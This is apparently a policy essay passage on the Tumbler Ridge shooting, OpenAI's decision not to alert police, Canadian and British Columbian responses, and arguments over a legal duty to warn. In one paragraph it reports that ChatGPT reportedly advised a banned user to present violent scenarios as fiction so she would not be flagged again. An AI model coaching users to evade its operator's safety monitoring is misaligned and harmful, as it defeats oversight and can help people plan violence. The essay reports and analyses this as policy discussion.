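The Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026 raised the question of when an operator should tell the police about a user, because OpenAI had already reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account and that a person had reviewed it before OpenAI closed it in June 2025. The company did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

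Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Eight months after her account was closed, she killed her mother and a sibling at home, then five children and an adult at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to TVN24's Polish-language report *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*.

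OpenAI had an unrelated meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack. TVN24 reports that OpenAI's representatives did not mention the account, and that the company asked to be put in touch with the police a day later. After the police named Van Rootselaar, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave this account to the police too.

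More telemetry would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because employees had already read the conversations and disagreed about what they meant. Better detection might have found her second account. A September report by the magazine Mother Jones, summarised in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, quoted ChatGPT advising her on that account to present violent scenarios as fiction so that OpenAI would not flag her again. If the report is accurate, the model was helping a banned user avoid the company's monitoring.

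### What governments and OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. The Logic reported that they threatened to change the law, through bills on privacy and online harms, if the company did not act. Two days later, O'Leary announced that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company could treat the danger as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's account to the police under these criteria.

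O'Leary said some of these changes were several months old, but OpenAI did not say exactly when it had made them when Global News asked. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that the minister, Evan Solomon, had also asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said the company had agreed to apply its new standards to old cases, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). By late September, his office said that OpenAI had reviewed past cases, but that it was too early to call its measures sufficient. Canada's AI Safety Institute was still examining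 the company's practices.

OpenAI could reassess old conversations only if it still had their text. If it had kept only the scores, it could have listed the accounts but not decided which ones to report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia has sued the company in California, alleging negligence and an unsafe product design. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports the province's claim that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by following its reviewers' advice to notify the police. In July the police had not ruled out criminal charges and a coroner's inquest had not yet been held, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*. The province has also asked the federal government to make AI companies more clearly accountable under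 the Criminal Code.

### Arguments for a duty to warn

The incident laws described earlier mostly deal with harm that has already happened. SB 53's category of catastrophic harm includes only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. US law allows an online service to tell the police about an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not generally require it to.

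The best-known model for such a requirement comes from psychotherapy. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Supporters of a similar duty for AI companies can argue that saving a life matters more than confidentiality, and that the potential victim has no other way to learn of the danger. A law would also replace standards that each company sets for itself and can change without telling anyone.

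Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a limited duty of this kind. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The Act does not mention chatbots, so it applies less clearly to a private conversation with one than to a social network. The Act does not require general monitoring.

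It is hard to know whether a warning would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI might have given them the evidence they were missing, or they might have treated it as one more concern about someone they already knew.

### Arguments against routine reports to the police

Suppose that 100 of a service's billion users are planning to kill someone, and that software and reviewers together identify 80 of them while wrongly reporting one in 100,000 of the other users. The police would receive about 10,080 reports, and only one in 126 would be correct. A stricter standard might cut the false reports to 1,000 and the correct ones to 40. One report in 26 would then be correct, but the company would miss 60 of the 100 people planning to kill.

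Preventing a murder might justify 125 mistaken visits, but those visits can harm a novelist, or a frightened teenager who described a violent thought to get help with it. Armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in the chatbot, so it can't calm them down or direct them to a helpline. People who do intend violence can move to a local model or call their plan a story, as Van Rootselaar reportedly did.

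A duty to report "to the police" would also mean different things in different countries. The same system that reports a planned shooting in Canada could report a planned protest in a country that treats protest as a violent crime. A law could prevent this by covering only serious threats to life and excluding political offences, but a company that operates in many countries would still face pressure from other governments.

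Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) argues for openness instead of routine reports to the police. OpenAI has promised some transparency about its referrals. It could publish how many accounts its software flags for violence, how many a person reviews, how many the company reports, and how often the police find a real threat. Outsiders could then judge whether its threshold for reporting is too high or too low, which they can't do from a single tragedy.

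A narrow duty to warn seems easier to justify than routine reporting. It would apply only after a trained reviewer had read the conversation and concluded that someone's life was in serious danger. It would not require a named victim or a date, because a strict test can miss a lot, as OpenAI's old threshold did.

Even this duty would give companies more reason not to review accounts. Much of the case against OpenAI rests on what its employees had read, and a company that had never reviewed the account would not face that evidence. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting companies that review threats carefully and report them in good faith, much as US law limits the liability of services that report child abuse material.

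They would also have to decide who must give the warning when the company that runs the model cannot read the conversation. With customer-held monitoring, OpenAI might know only that an account had triggered a severe alert for violence. Only the school, clinic or employer that held the text could tell the police whom to protect, so a duty to warn that applied only to AI companies would leave out the organizations able to carry it out.
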